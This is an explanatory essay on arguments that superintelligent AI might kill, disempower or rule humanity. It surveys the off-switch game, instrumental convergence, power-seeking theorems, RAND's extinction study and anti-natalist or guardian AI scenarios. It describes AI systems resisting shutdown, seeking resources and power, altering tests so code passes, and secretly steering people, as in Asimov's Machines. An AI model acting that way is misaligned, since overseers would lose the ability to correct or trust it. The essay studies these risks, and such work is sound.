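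Relying on the orthogonality thesis, Russell replies to Brooks that a machine may know that its plan causes problems for people, yet those problems are "none of its concern". In the AI Podcast interview *Stuart Russell*, he says that a machine should never treat its objective as "gospel truth". If it does, it will carry on even while people jump up and down shouting that it is about to destroy the world, because it believes it already knows the right goal.

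This reply is correct about the machine Russell describes, which has a fixed objective that leaves people out. But Brooks could answer that nobody needs to build such a machine. Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, rather than writing the models' goals as a formula, and those people would give a low rating to a plan to kill everyone. This training could make a model care about what it understands.

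A system rewarded for results that look good to people may learn to do what they meant, or it may learn to do whatever passes their checks. Either way it needs to understand people, so they can't tell from its understanding which it has learned. Some current systems pass tests of their code by altering the tests, which suggests that the second possibility is real.

Marklund and colleagues regard objectives learned from human judgements as approximations too, so their theorems cover these objectives. But companies usually stop training a model and release it in a fixed form, and the released model is not explicitly optimising anything when people use it. Some researchers worry that it might still behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions it would be safe.

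### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. His slides for a 2020 talk set out three principles: a robot's only goal should be to satisfy human preferences, it should be uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as evidence about them. He calls the resulting problem an assistance game, because the person and the machine have the same goal but only the person knows what it is.

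In an example from Russell (2019), a woman values paperclips at 49 cents each and staples at 51 cents, but her robot doesn't know which she prefers. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot will watch her and then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Making two staples would earn her the most at first, $1.02, but the robot would then conclude that she wants staples and make 90 of them, bringing the total to $46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only $1.00 at first, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is $51.00. She therefore does better by acting in a way that teaches the robot what she wants, and the robot has a reason to watch her.

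*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to switching a machine off. A robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or tell a person the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot has a climate plan that it believes has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows whether the plan is good, she will allow it in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. A robot that wants what she wants therefore gains 5 by leaving the off switch working, and has no reason to disable it. A robot that was certain of its objective could gain nothing from her decision, and might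 lose.

But people sometimes make the wrong choice, which makes waiting less valuable. When the robot is confident, waiting is worth less than acting sooner.

| Chance that the plan is good, in the robot's view | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

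Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence might see adults in much the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to let people switch it off if it is too sure of what they want and knows that they are irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people have limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

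Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot pick a good plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. A system redesigning the world's energy supply would have an enormous number of possible actions.

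Uncertainty also shrinks as a robot learns. In the game, the robot can find out what people want only by letting them decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself. This would do no harm if the robot had learned people's preferences correctly, but the possibilities it started with might not include their true preferences. If a climate system is uncertain only about how much people care about temperature and cost, it can resolve that uncertainty and still give no weight to human lives. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that a robot with mistaken assumptions of this kind may ignore an order to shut down.

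Companies do not usually train their models to stay uncertain in this way. In the common method, as Marklund and colleagues describe it, developers collect people's choices between pairs of results, fit a model that predicts those choices, and then train the AI to score well by that model. The AI then treats this estimate of human preferences as settled. Marklund and colleagues think that updating the estimate continually, while people watch what the system does, might reduce the danger without making the system less capable.

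Even a machine that deferred perfectly to people would need a rule for choosing which people to defer to. In the 2025 lecture that Cheng summarises, Russell asked whether an AI should follow the preferences of its designer, its user or everybody, and how much weight to give future generations. He also asked whether it should respect manipulated preferences. His climate example raises this last question, because a system that persuaded people not to have children would then be giving them what they want.

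## An AI that finds people in its way

Russell's climate system removes people because they cause the emissions. An AI could also come into conflict with people while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a harmless-sounding example, a robot that plays chess. The robot can't win games once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to break into other people's computers, because more computing power would let it look further ahead in a game. And it has a reason to resist if its owner tries to turn it into a draughts player, because it would then win fewer chess games.

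Bostrom's 2012 claim that very different agents would share instrumental goals like these is now called "instrumental convergence". Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* retells his best-known example, in which people ask an advanced AI for as many paper clips as possible, and it turns the Earth and then parts of space into paper clip factories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the most pessimistic version of this fear in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that nobody writes a modern AI's goals. Companies adjust billions of numbers until the system does well in training, and can't tell from those numbers what goals it has acquired. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception and like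 sweetness enough to invent calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to end up just as far from what its makers trained it for. They think very few such goals would be best served by a world with people in it, and that nobody would get a second attempt.

Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Almost any final goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and for a system that keeps running and keeps the same goal.
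2. A sufficiently capable system will therefore seek resources and resist people who try to switch it off or change its goal.
3. People can switch it off or build a rival, and they use land, matter and energy that it could use.
4. Its goals give too little weight to people's lives and freedom to hold it back.
5. It can overpower people at a small cost compared with what it gains.
6. So it has good reason to take power away from people or kill them, and probably will.

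The argument can fail at any step. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of the six claims in a similar argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people could build powerful, goal-directed AI by 2070, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive, and a 65% chance that some of those misaligned systems would seek power over people on a large scale. He gave a 40% chance that this would end with humanity losing all power, and a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true, so they multiply to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%, still far below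 the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Killing people on purpose and by accident

An AI might kill people as a means to an end, because they could switch it off or build a competitor. It might also kill them as a side effect of doing something else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider harmful side effects the most important concern, and quote Stephen Hawking's comparison of humanity to ants in the way of a hydroelectric project.

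Machines that were indifferent to people could still make the planet uninhabitable through industrial growth alone. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If machines doubled that rate every year, using nuclear fusion or some other source that doesn't depend on sunlight, then after a little more than nine years the waste heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That is about six times as much extra heat as a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap, and climate scientists expect one doubling to warm the planet by about 3°C.

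An AI that kills people only because they threaten it can stop once they are harmless, for example if it has taken away their computers. Disarming people would not prevent deaths from the heat produced by industrial growth. But such growth takes time, and people would notice the construction long before the heat killed them. If they tried to stop it, they would become a threat to the AI as well.

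### The power-seeking theorem

Several researchers have tried to prove that seeking power helps with most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes the world as a set of states, like positions in a board game, and actions that lead from one state to another. A goal gives each state a reward, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

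They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In a given state, an agent's power is

power = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible goals, of (best total reward from this state − reward for this state itself)

γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, and the subtraction leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5, the average of a single random reward. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of about 0.67, the average of the better of two random rewards. With nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9.

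A very patient agent might be able to end up in any of 1,000 states, one of which is being switched off. If a goal ranks one state above all the others, and we shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, being switched off will have the highest reward in only one in every thousand shuffles. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the outcomes open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, then, under certain conditions, at least as many shuffled goals favour the first action as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single end state, while staying alive leaves thousands within reach. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's own score.

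The proof covers optimal agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely, and real systems are rarely optimal. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends it to many agents that are not optimal, as long as changing their settings could redirect them to different outcomes. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

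Counting every shuffle equally is also a poor guide to what companies will build. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so some goals are much more likely than others. In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the theorem, because it misled people into thinking they could learn much about trained agents from optimal ones.

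Thorstad gives another reason for doubt. He imagines replacing the switched-off state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 9,000 states and the rest of the world has 999, about nine in ten shuffled goals favour going there. By this reasoning, people could perhaps make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. This seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same. If so, the number of states is weak evidence of whether an agent would avoid being switched off.

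This objection doesn't apply to Omohundro's argument, which doesn't rely on counting anything. The robot in his example resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it's off.

### How much power an AI would want

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power might help with most goals, that most intelligent agents might therefore seek it, and that they might seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control. The fear depends on the third claim, and Thorstad finds the leading arguments for it inadequate. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because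 they care at least modestly about the people who live in rival states.

Whether a little concern for people is enough depends on what else the system values. Suppose an AI gives a value of 1 to every star whose energy it can use, and −1,000 to disempowering humanity. It will leave people alone if disempowering them would gain it ten stars, but not if it would gain a billion. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and asks why anyone should expect companies to train and release systems with such lopsided values. Swamping can't happen when the rest of the AI's goal is limited, for example to making a thousand paper clips. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even this AI might keep acquiring resources to recount its paper clips, since it could never be completely certain of the total. But the gain from each recount would be tiny, so a slight concern for people would outweigh it.

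In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires unchanged, and having more choices later. Suppose an agent has ten choices, nine with a certain outcome and one that depends on a coin toss between two further outcomes. If the agent values each outcome at random between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best choice only about 4% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten choices were equally likely to be best. The toss is worth the average of two values, which is less likely to be very high than a single value.

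Gallow finds no such bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, including resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fear weakly at best. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's own options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with. But companies do not choose an AI's goals at random. If an AI happens to want unlimited amounts of something that takes energy, it has a reason to acquire energy, whatever is true of the average goal.

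Philosophers have also disputed the claim that a rational agent would protect its goal. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and doesn't take the steps needed to achieve it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't fail in this way, because it no longer has the goal. If the chess robot lets its owner turn it into a draughts player, it will have no reason to regret the lost chess games. A comment on the paper on the forum LessWrong replies that AI systems may well judge the future by their current values, as people roughly do. A father who refuses a pill that would stop him loving his children is judging the future this way. So an AI could protect its goals even if rationality doesn't require it to, and developers may have some choice about whether it does.

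### Drives that nobody designed

LeCun objects that AI would have destructive drives only if people built them in, because it did not evolve as humans did. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In their view, humans have both because their ancestors had to survive and compete for status in groups, but intelligence itself does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do.

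This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would fear death or enjoy power. But Omohundro's chess robot needs neither motive, just as a plumber can protect his van simply because he needs it for work. This kind of reason should also disappear once the job is done. An AI that wants to keep running only to finish a report has no reason to object to being switched off afterwards.

Training strengthens whatever led to success, so it might select for AI agents that get around interruptions, even if nobody asked for that. Suppose a company trains an agent on programming tasks that take many hours, and rewards it only when the program works. Agents that run out of computing time, lose their passwords or let another process shut them down halfway will fail, and agents that avoid these problems will be rewarded. The strength of this effect depends on the tasks. If the company also rewards the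 agent for stopping when told to, training should strengthen that as well.

### Whether trade would pay better than conflict

Rendall and colleagues describe a danger that arises before an AI becomes unbeatable. People may fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI may expect them to shut it down, so each side could have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to remedy this by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would have something to lose from a fight.

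Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and all-out war is worth 1 to each. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1. If trade would bring each side another 10 over the years, peace is worth 13, and staying peaceful is better than attacking a peaceful opponent. Attacking is still better against an opponent that is about to attack, so the two sides also need some way to trust each other.

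An AI and a human could both gain from trade even if the AI were better at everything. Suppose the AI could write 1,000 pages of code or repair ten machines in an hour, and a technician could write one page or repair one machine. The AI could write 100 pages in the time it takes to repair one machine. If it gives the technician ten pages to do the repair instead, it ends up with 90 more pages than if it had done the repair itself, and he gets ten pages for an hour in which he could have written one.

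People who expect coexistence also appeal to biology. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among them, even though the wolves could eat their young, and the wolves catch more rodents among the monkeys than alone. Humans mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to exterminate people, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them, for example by developing its own energy source instead of taking theirs. However, the species that share the planet with humans today are the ones that survived. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow within about thirty years of its discovery, and the moas of New Zealand in perhaps two centuries.

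The theory of trade shows that both sides gain compared with not trading, but not that trading beats robbery. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million horses by 1960, because tractors did the work more cheaply and horses still needed feed. Suppose people use resources that would be worth 10 a year to an AI, and sell it services worth 2. The AI would gain 8 a year by taking everything. It would take a thousand years to recover the cost of conquest if that cost were 8,000, but only one year if it were 8. Trade therefore protects people best while machines depend on their work and people can still make an attack expensive. With a superintelligence that has its own robots, both conditions might fail.

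### The price of sparing humanity

The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could harvest energy from the whole solar system would give up very little by leaving people alone. Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that this does not mean it would do so. Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 merely because it was a similarly tiny fraction of his wealth. To leave people alone, the AI would have to care about them at least a little, or get something in return.

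Even a very small amount of concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare them, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might well have that much. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if an AI cared slightly about something like people, it would probably not care about them as they are now and might reshape them, just as people who were fond of wolves bred them into pugs.

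Sparing Earth would also set an AI back more at first than the comparison with the Sun suggests. An AI that starts on Earth would find its first factory sites, metals and power stations here, and using other planets instead would take longer. The delay might not matter to a patient system, since Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that a civilisation loses only about one five-billionth of the universe it could ever reach for each year it waits. But an AI racing a rival would risk falling behind if it waited.

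An AI that spared people because doing so took few resources would run a greater risk if it also left them free to build another superintelligence. It could remove that threat without killing anybody by controlling their computers and laboratories. Humanity might therefore avoid extinction but remain permanently powerless, which also counts as an existential catastrophe.

### RAND's study of extinction

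*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Vermeer and his two colleagues tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population.

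They examined three routes, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion on each.

| Route | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Some people would survive even if every warhead exploded |
| Pathogens | Researchers could not rule out extinction | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
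| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Somebody would have to make enormous quantities of potent greenhouse gases in secret |

Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough for the last route, because people could move towards the poles. Similarly, Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive.

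RAND also found that, on any of these routes, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after its human maintainers had died. Today's AI fails the last condition, because the power stations and data centres it runs on would stop without people. The finding on nuclear war depends on present safeguards. Gulf News reports RAND's warning that this finding could change if governments gave AI a role in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

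The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for action on these dangers, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that a superintelligence would not have to use any of the three routes, and that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that had already taken control could kill the rest of humanity over any length of time.

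That criticism also weakens RAND's claim that an AI would have to aim at extinction to cause it. The researchers thought nobody could heat the planet enough to cause extinction by accident, partly because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. An AI that already ruled would not need to hide anything, and its factories could overheat the planet even if it had no such aim. But this reply assumes that an AI has taken over, which is the point in dispute, and a human victory in 1940 is poor evidence that a machine could do so.

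Alvin Moon, a mathematician at RAND, has since worked with his colleague Benjamin Boudreaux on how people might lose control without an attack. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says this loss of control could feel like a convenience, with people's decisions becoming easier and easier until AI had shaped every option they had.

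## An AI that judges humanity harmful or rules it for its own good

An AI might also turn against people because it disapproves of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that a model could take moral ideas it has read about to extremes. For example, it might decide that exterminating humanity is justified because humans eat animals and have driven some species to extinction.

In an essay for Merion West, the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan predicts that AGI will ask whether humans are good stewards of the planet and quickly conclude that they are not. He notes that people eat about 92 billion land animals a year, or roughly eleven per person, and cut down 40 square miles of tropical rainforest a day. He also expects AGI to have a selfish motive, since it would rather live on a stable planet full of renewable resources than in a wasteland.

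These facts alone do not justify removing anybody. The AI would also have to care about animals or wild nature for their own sake, give them enough weight to justify killing people, and find no better way to protect them. A very capable AI would probably find one. In 2018 Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated that if everybody stopped eating animal products, the world would need about three quarters less farmland. An AI that invented substitutes people liked better than meat could return most farmland to nature without harming anyone. Istvan himself lists technological fixes and a work strike by the AI as alternatives to violence.

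### What environmental ethics asks for

Some environmental philosophy sounds more threatening. The American ecologist Aldo Leopold wrote in 1949 that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things. This principle could justify shooting deer to save young trees, but it also seems to allow culling humans. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan called such views "environmental fascism" because they would sacrifice individuals to the whole. Leopold's defender J. Baird Callicott replied that duties to nature add to the older duties people have to one another, much as a woman who becomes a citizen of a new country still has to look after her children.

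In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every living thing has the same inherent worth. He thought other species would mostly be better off without humans, but he also held that people must go on respecting one another as persons. Arne Naess and George Sessions, the founders of deep ecology, wrote in 1984 that other life could flourish only if the human population fell substantially, but they did not propose killing anyone. Istvan mentions the activist Les Knight because he wants humanity to die out completely, but even Knight wants this to happen through people choosing to have no more children.

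These writers support, at most, a voluntary reduction in the human population. But an AI could do what Regan feared and apply one of their principles without the others.

An AI that cared about species would also want something different from one that cared about suffering. If people disappeared, forests would spread and many rare species would recover. But a female cod lays millions of eggs, and on average only about two of her young survive to breed. Most of the rest starve or get eaten, so if fish can suffer, the ocean may contain a great deal of suffering. An AI that cared about suffering might therefore prefer to keep people, who could at least try to reduce it.

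The British scientist James Lovelock thought intelligent machines would have a practical reason to look after the living Earth. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the planet fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted machines that think 10,000 times as fast as people. The Sun is slowly growing hotter, and he argued that neither organic nor electronic life could last on an ocean planet much above 50°C. Plants and plankton help cool the Earth, for example by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, so the machines would want to preserve them.

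This is a reason to keep forests and plankton, which cooled the planet long before humans existed. It is a much weaker reason to keep people, and Lovelock expected the machines to regard people roughly as people regard plants. The argument also assumes that the machines stay on Earth and have no easier way to cool it, such as mirrors in space. The Sun brightens by only about 1% every hundred million years, so the machines would have plenty of time to build mirrors.

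### An AI that would spare people from existing

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a benevolent superintelligence that respects humans' interests and understands their values better than they do. It knows that they want all sentient beings to be happy, but it discovers that living creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experiences. It also notices that people think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier, and infers that they value reducing suffering even more than happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

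In Metzinger's story, humans fail to see this because of "existence bias". Evolution made them do almost anything to go on living, whether or not it is good for them. The superintelligence has no such bias and would end its own existence if it saw good reason to. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, protects itself so that it can keep playing.

Metzinger says the scenario is not a prediction, and he gives it no probability. He points out that anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into the world, generally oppose killing those who already exist. The AI in his scenario would try to persuade humanity to stop having children. But he expects people to declare war on it immediately, and it would then have to decide whether to give in or fight.

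The philosophical argument is older than the fear of AI. Karl Popper had suggested that people should aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer if humanity goes on living, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Anyone who cares only about reducing suffering would have to call this a duty, though almost everybody would call it wicked. Popper also held that people should resist tyranny, and Smart admitted that such a ruler might count as a tyrant. But he thought the main reason to resist tyrants is the misery they cause in the long run, and this ruler would leave nobody alive to suffer it.

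Knutsson (2017) argues that counting happiness as well as suffering, as traditional utilitarians do, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose somebody could measure all the happiness and suffering in three possible futures.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry on | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Happier beings replace people | 300 | 60 | 240 |

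An AI that only minimised suffering would choose a world with no sentient life, and an AI that maximised happiness minus suffering would replace everyone with happier beings, perhaps conscious machines. People would be safe from either AI only if it also gave weight to something else, such as their right to live or the plans they have made.

Metzinger leaves open whether his AI would give suffering absolute priority or just extra weight. With these invented figures, human life is worthwhile overall as long as suffering counts less than two and a half times as much as happiness. If it counts three times as much, the balance falls to −20 and the AI would prefer that nobody existed.

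Real figures would be much harder to find. Knutsson reports that two experts rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10, and one gave chickens raised for meat a 3 while the other gave them −8. In 1996, the psychologists Ed and Carol Diener reviewed surveys and found that most respondents in most countries said they were happy. Metzinger's AI would attribute these answers to existence bias. People can be wrong about their own lives, but if no report of happiness could count against Metzinger's premise, the premise is very hard to test.

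Metzinger accepts that this premise might be false, or that people might make it false with meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain. The superintelligence could help them. An AI that could cure depression and chronic pain, as Amodei hopes AI will, would have much less reason to conclude that people are better off not existing. Metzinger answers that even if every human became a "vegan Buddha", wild animals would still suffer.

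Gloor argues in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* that the verdict depends mostly on what the AI's makers mean by "ethics". If the AI infers people's values from their choices, it can never conclude that they are biased towards staying alive, because they nearly always choose to stay alive. If it asks what better-informed and more consistent versions of them would want, it might reach Metzinger's conclusion, but there are many ways to work that out. So somebody has to make difficult philosophical decisions before the AI can start. Gloor also thinks that adding up good and bad experiences leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

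### Whether a cleverer machine would be a better judge

If greater intelligence brings moral insight, people might have to take an AI's verdict that humanity is harmful seriously. In a plain-language account of his work, also called *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported Nazi Germany. This suggests that clever people also tend to reason better about morality. But the Nobel Prize-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were enthusiastic Nazis, and nearly half of German doctors joined the party.

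In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung grants that a superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner in the world. But it could write excellent ethics papers and still have no wish to do what they recommend, because moral reasoning is part of intelligence and, according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't determine goals. Like Omohundro's chess robot, an AI that wants only paper clips would have no reason to change its goal.

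The philosopher Olle Häggström has described a way around this reply. If moral truths exist regardless of what anyone thinks, if a superintelligence could discover them, and if nobody can sincerely judge an action right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it, then a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the claim about moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the claim about motivation.

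Dung replies that the claim about motivation concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a professor of ethics gives excellent advice but feels no desire to follow any of it, philosophers who accept the claim can say that he is only using the words and doesn't really judge anything right or wrong. They could also say that a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone never made a sincere moral judgement, but Dung writes that this "is not comforting."

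In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig thinks it is a mistake to separate what an agent believes from what it wants. An AI told to make as many paper clips as possible has to decide what a paper clip is, including whether bent wire still counts once the AI has used up all the paper and everyone who might use the clips. Its answer depends on its understanding of the world, which will change as it learns. Totschnig also thinks a general intelligence would ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and would drop one that it could not justify by any value it recognised. He concludes that people need not fear a paper clip maximiser, but also can't expect to control an AI that chooses its own values.

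His argument assumes that an AI would stop wanting something once it saw no justification for it. People often keep wanting things in that situation, as when someone learns that evolution gave her a taste for sugar and still likes cake. Dung compares an AI's final goal to basic drives such as hunger, which people do not give up by reflecting on them. He also points out that researchers have trained systems to pursue almost any score in a video game, and that one system kept going round in circles because it earned points that way. He leaves open whether a system trained to do a wide range of complex work in the real world could be given just any goal.

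Even if Totschnig is right, people might not like the values the AI chose. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are objective, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow them whether or not its designers want it to. Such arguments offer little reassurance, because objective morality might condemn humanity. Dung remarks in a footnote that if human extinction really were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it.

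People would still need to know whether the AI was right. Suppose they think there is one chance in a thousand that humanity ought to end, and that an AI would certainly reach this conclusion if it were true. Suppose faulty training would also lead one AI in twenty to this conclusion if it were false. If an AI then announces that humanity should end, there is only about a 2% chance that it is correct. A good argument should raise that chance, but a superintelligence could probably make a bad argument sound good. People could also wait and check, since they can't undo extinction. Someone who accepted all of Metzinger's premises would answer that every year of waiting adds to the suffering.

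### Guardians in fiction

An AI that disapproved of how people live might try to make them live better. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, say that people want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman" for safety's sake, and ask whether such machines would eventually have to police human values. Such a machine might limit flights, meat, births or electricity simply because the limits worked.

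Isaac Asimov imagined a gentle version of AI rule in his 1950 story *The Evitable Conflict*. Four great computers, the Machines, plan the world economy and have ended war and hunger. Then small problems appear, such as a steel surplus and a delay in building a canal. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing them deliberately. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being, but the Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole, which lets them do slight harm to individuals. They believe that humanity needs them, so they arrange for their opponents to lose influence or a good job. They keep their control secret because knowing about it would hurt people's pride.

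The world's chief official is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, since people have always been at the mercy of economic forces they didn't understand. She has a point about those forces. But people can look for the causes of a recession without anyone hiding them, whereas the machines conceal what they are doing and try to get their critics dismissed.

The machines in Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published three years earlier, are much less subtle. At the end, the main character tells them he is perfectly happy so that they won't operate on his brain. An AI that asked people whether they were content under its rule might therefore learn little from their answers.

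### Saving the planet by force

In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021), Coeckelbergh asks whether AI can save the planet, and whether people would have to give up their political freedom for it to do so. The title refers to *Leviathan* (1651), in which Thomas Hobbes argued that people should submit to a powerful ruler because life without one would be violent and short. People could be tempted to submit to an AI in the same way, to protect themselves from climate change.

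Coeckelbergh rejects authoritarian solutions, but he also thinks freedom means more than being left alone. In *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (2023), he draws on a philosophical approach concerned with what people are actually able to do and be. A farmer whose fields have turned to desert is less free in this sense, even though nobody has given him any orders. Limiting other people's emissions might make him freer. That is a good reason for some limits, but a green dictator could use it to justify almost any limit.

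Coeckelbergh also discusses nudging, which means arranging people's options so that they tend to choose well, without forbidding the alternatives. A canteen might list bean stew first on the menu to get customers to eat less meat. People can usually notice such a nudge and order the beef anyway. But an AI that knew each person's habits and weak moments might nudge so effectively that almost nobody would resist. Russell's climate system, which persuades people to have fewer children, would also leave them formally free to choose.

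Governments have already tried limiting births. Between 1976 and 1977, during a state of emergency, India sterilised more than eight million people, many of them under pressure. The average Chinese woman had nearly six children in 1970 and fewer than three by the end of the decade, before the one-child policy began. The government ended that policy in 2016, but the number of births soon began to fall even faster. These cases suggest that officials can easily overestimate the good a harsh limit does and their ability to reverse it. A superintelligence might predict the effects better, but people would need a way to check its predictions before obeying it.

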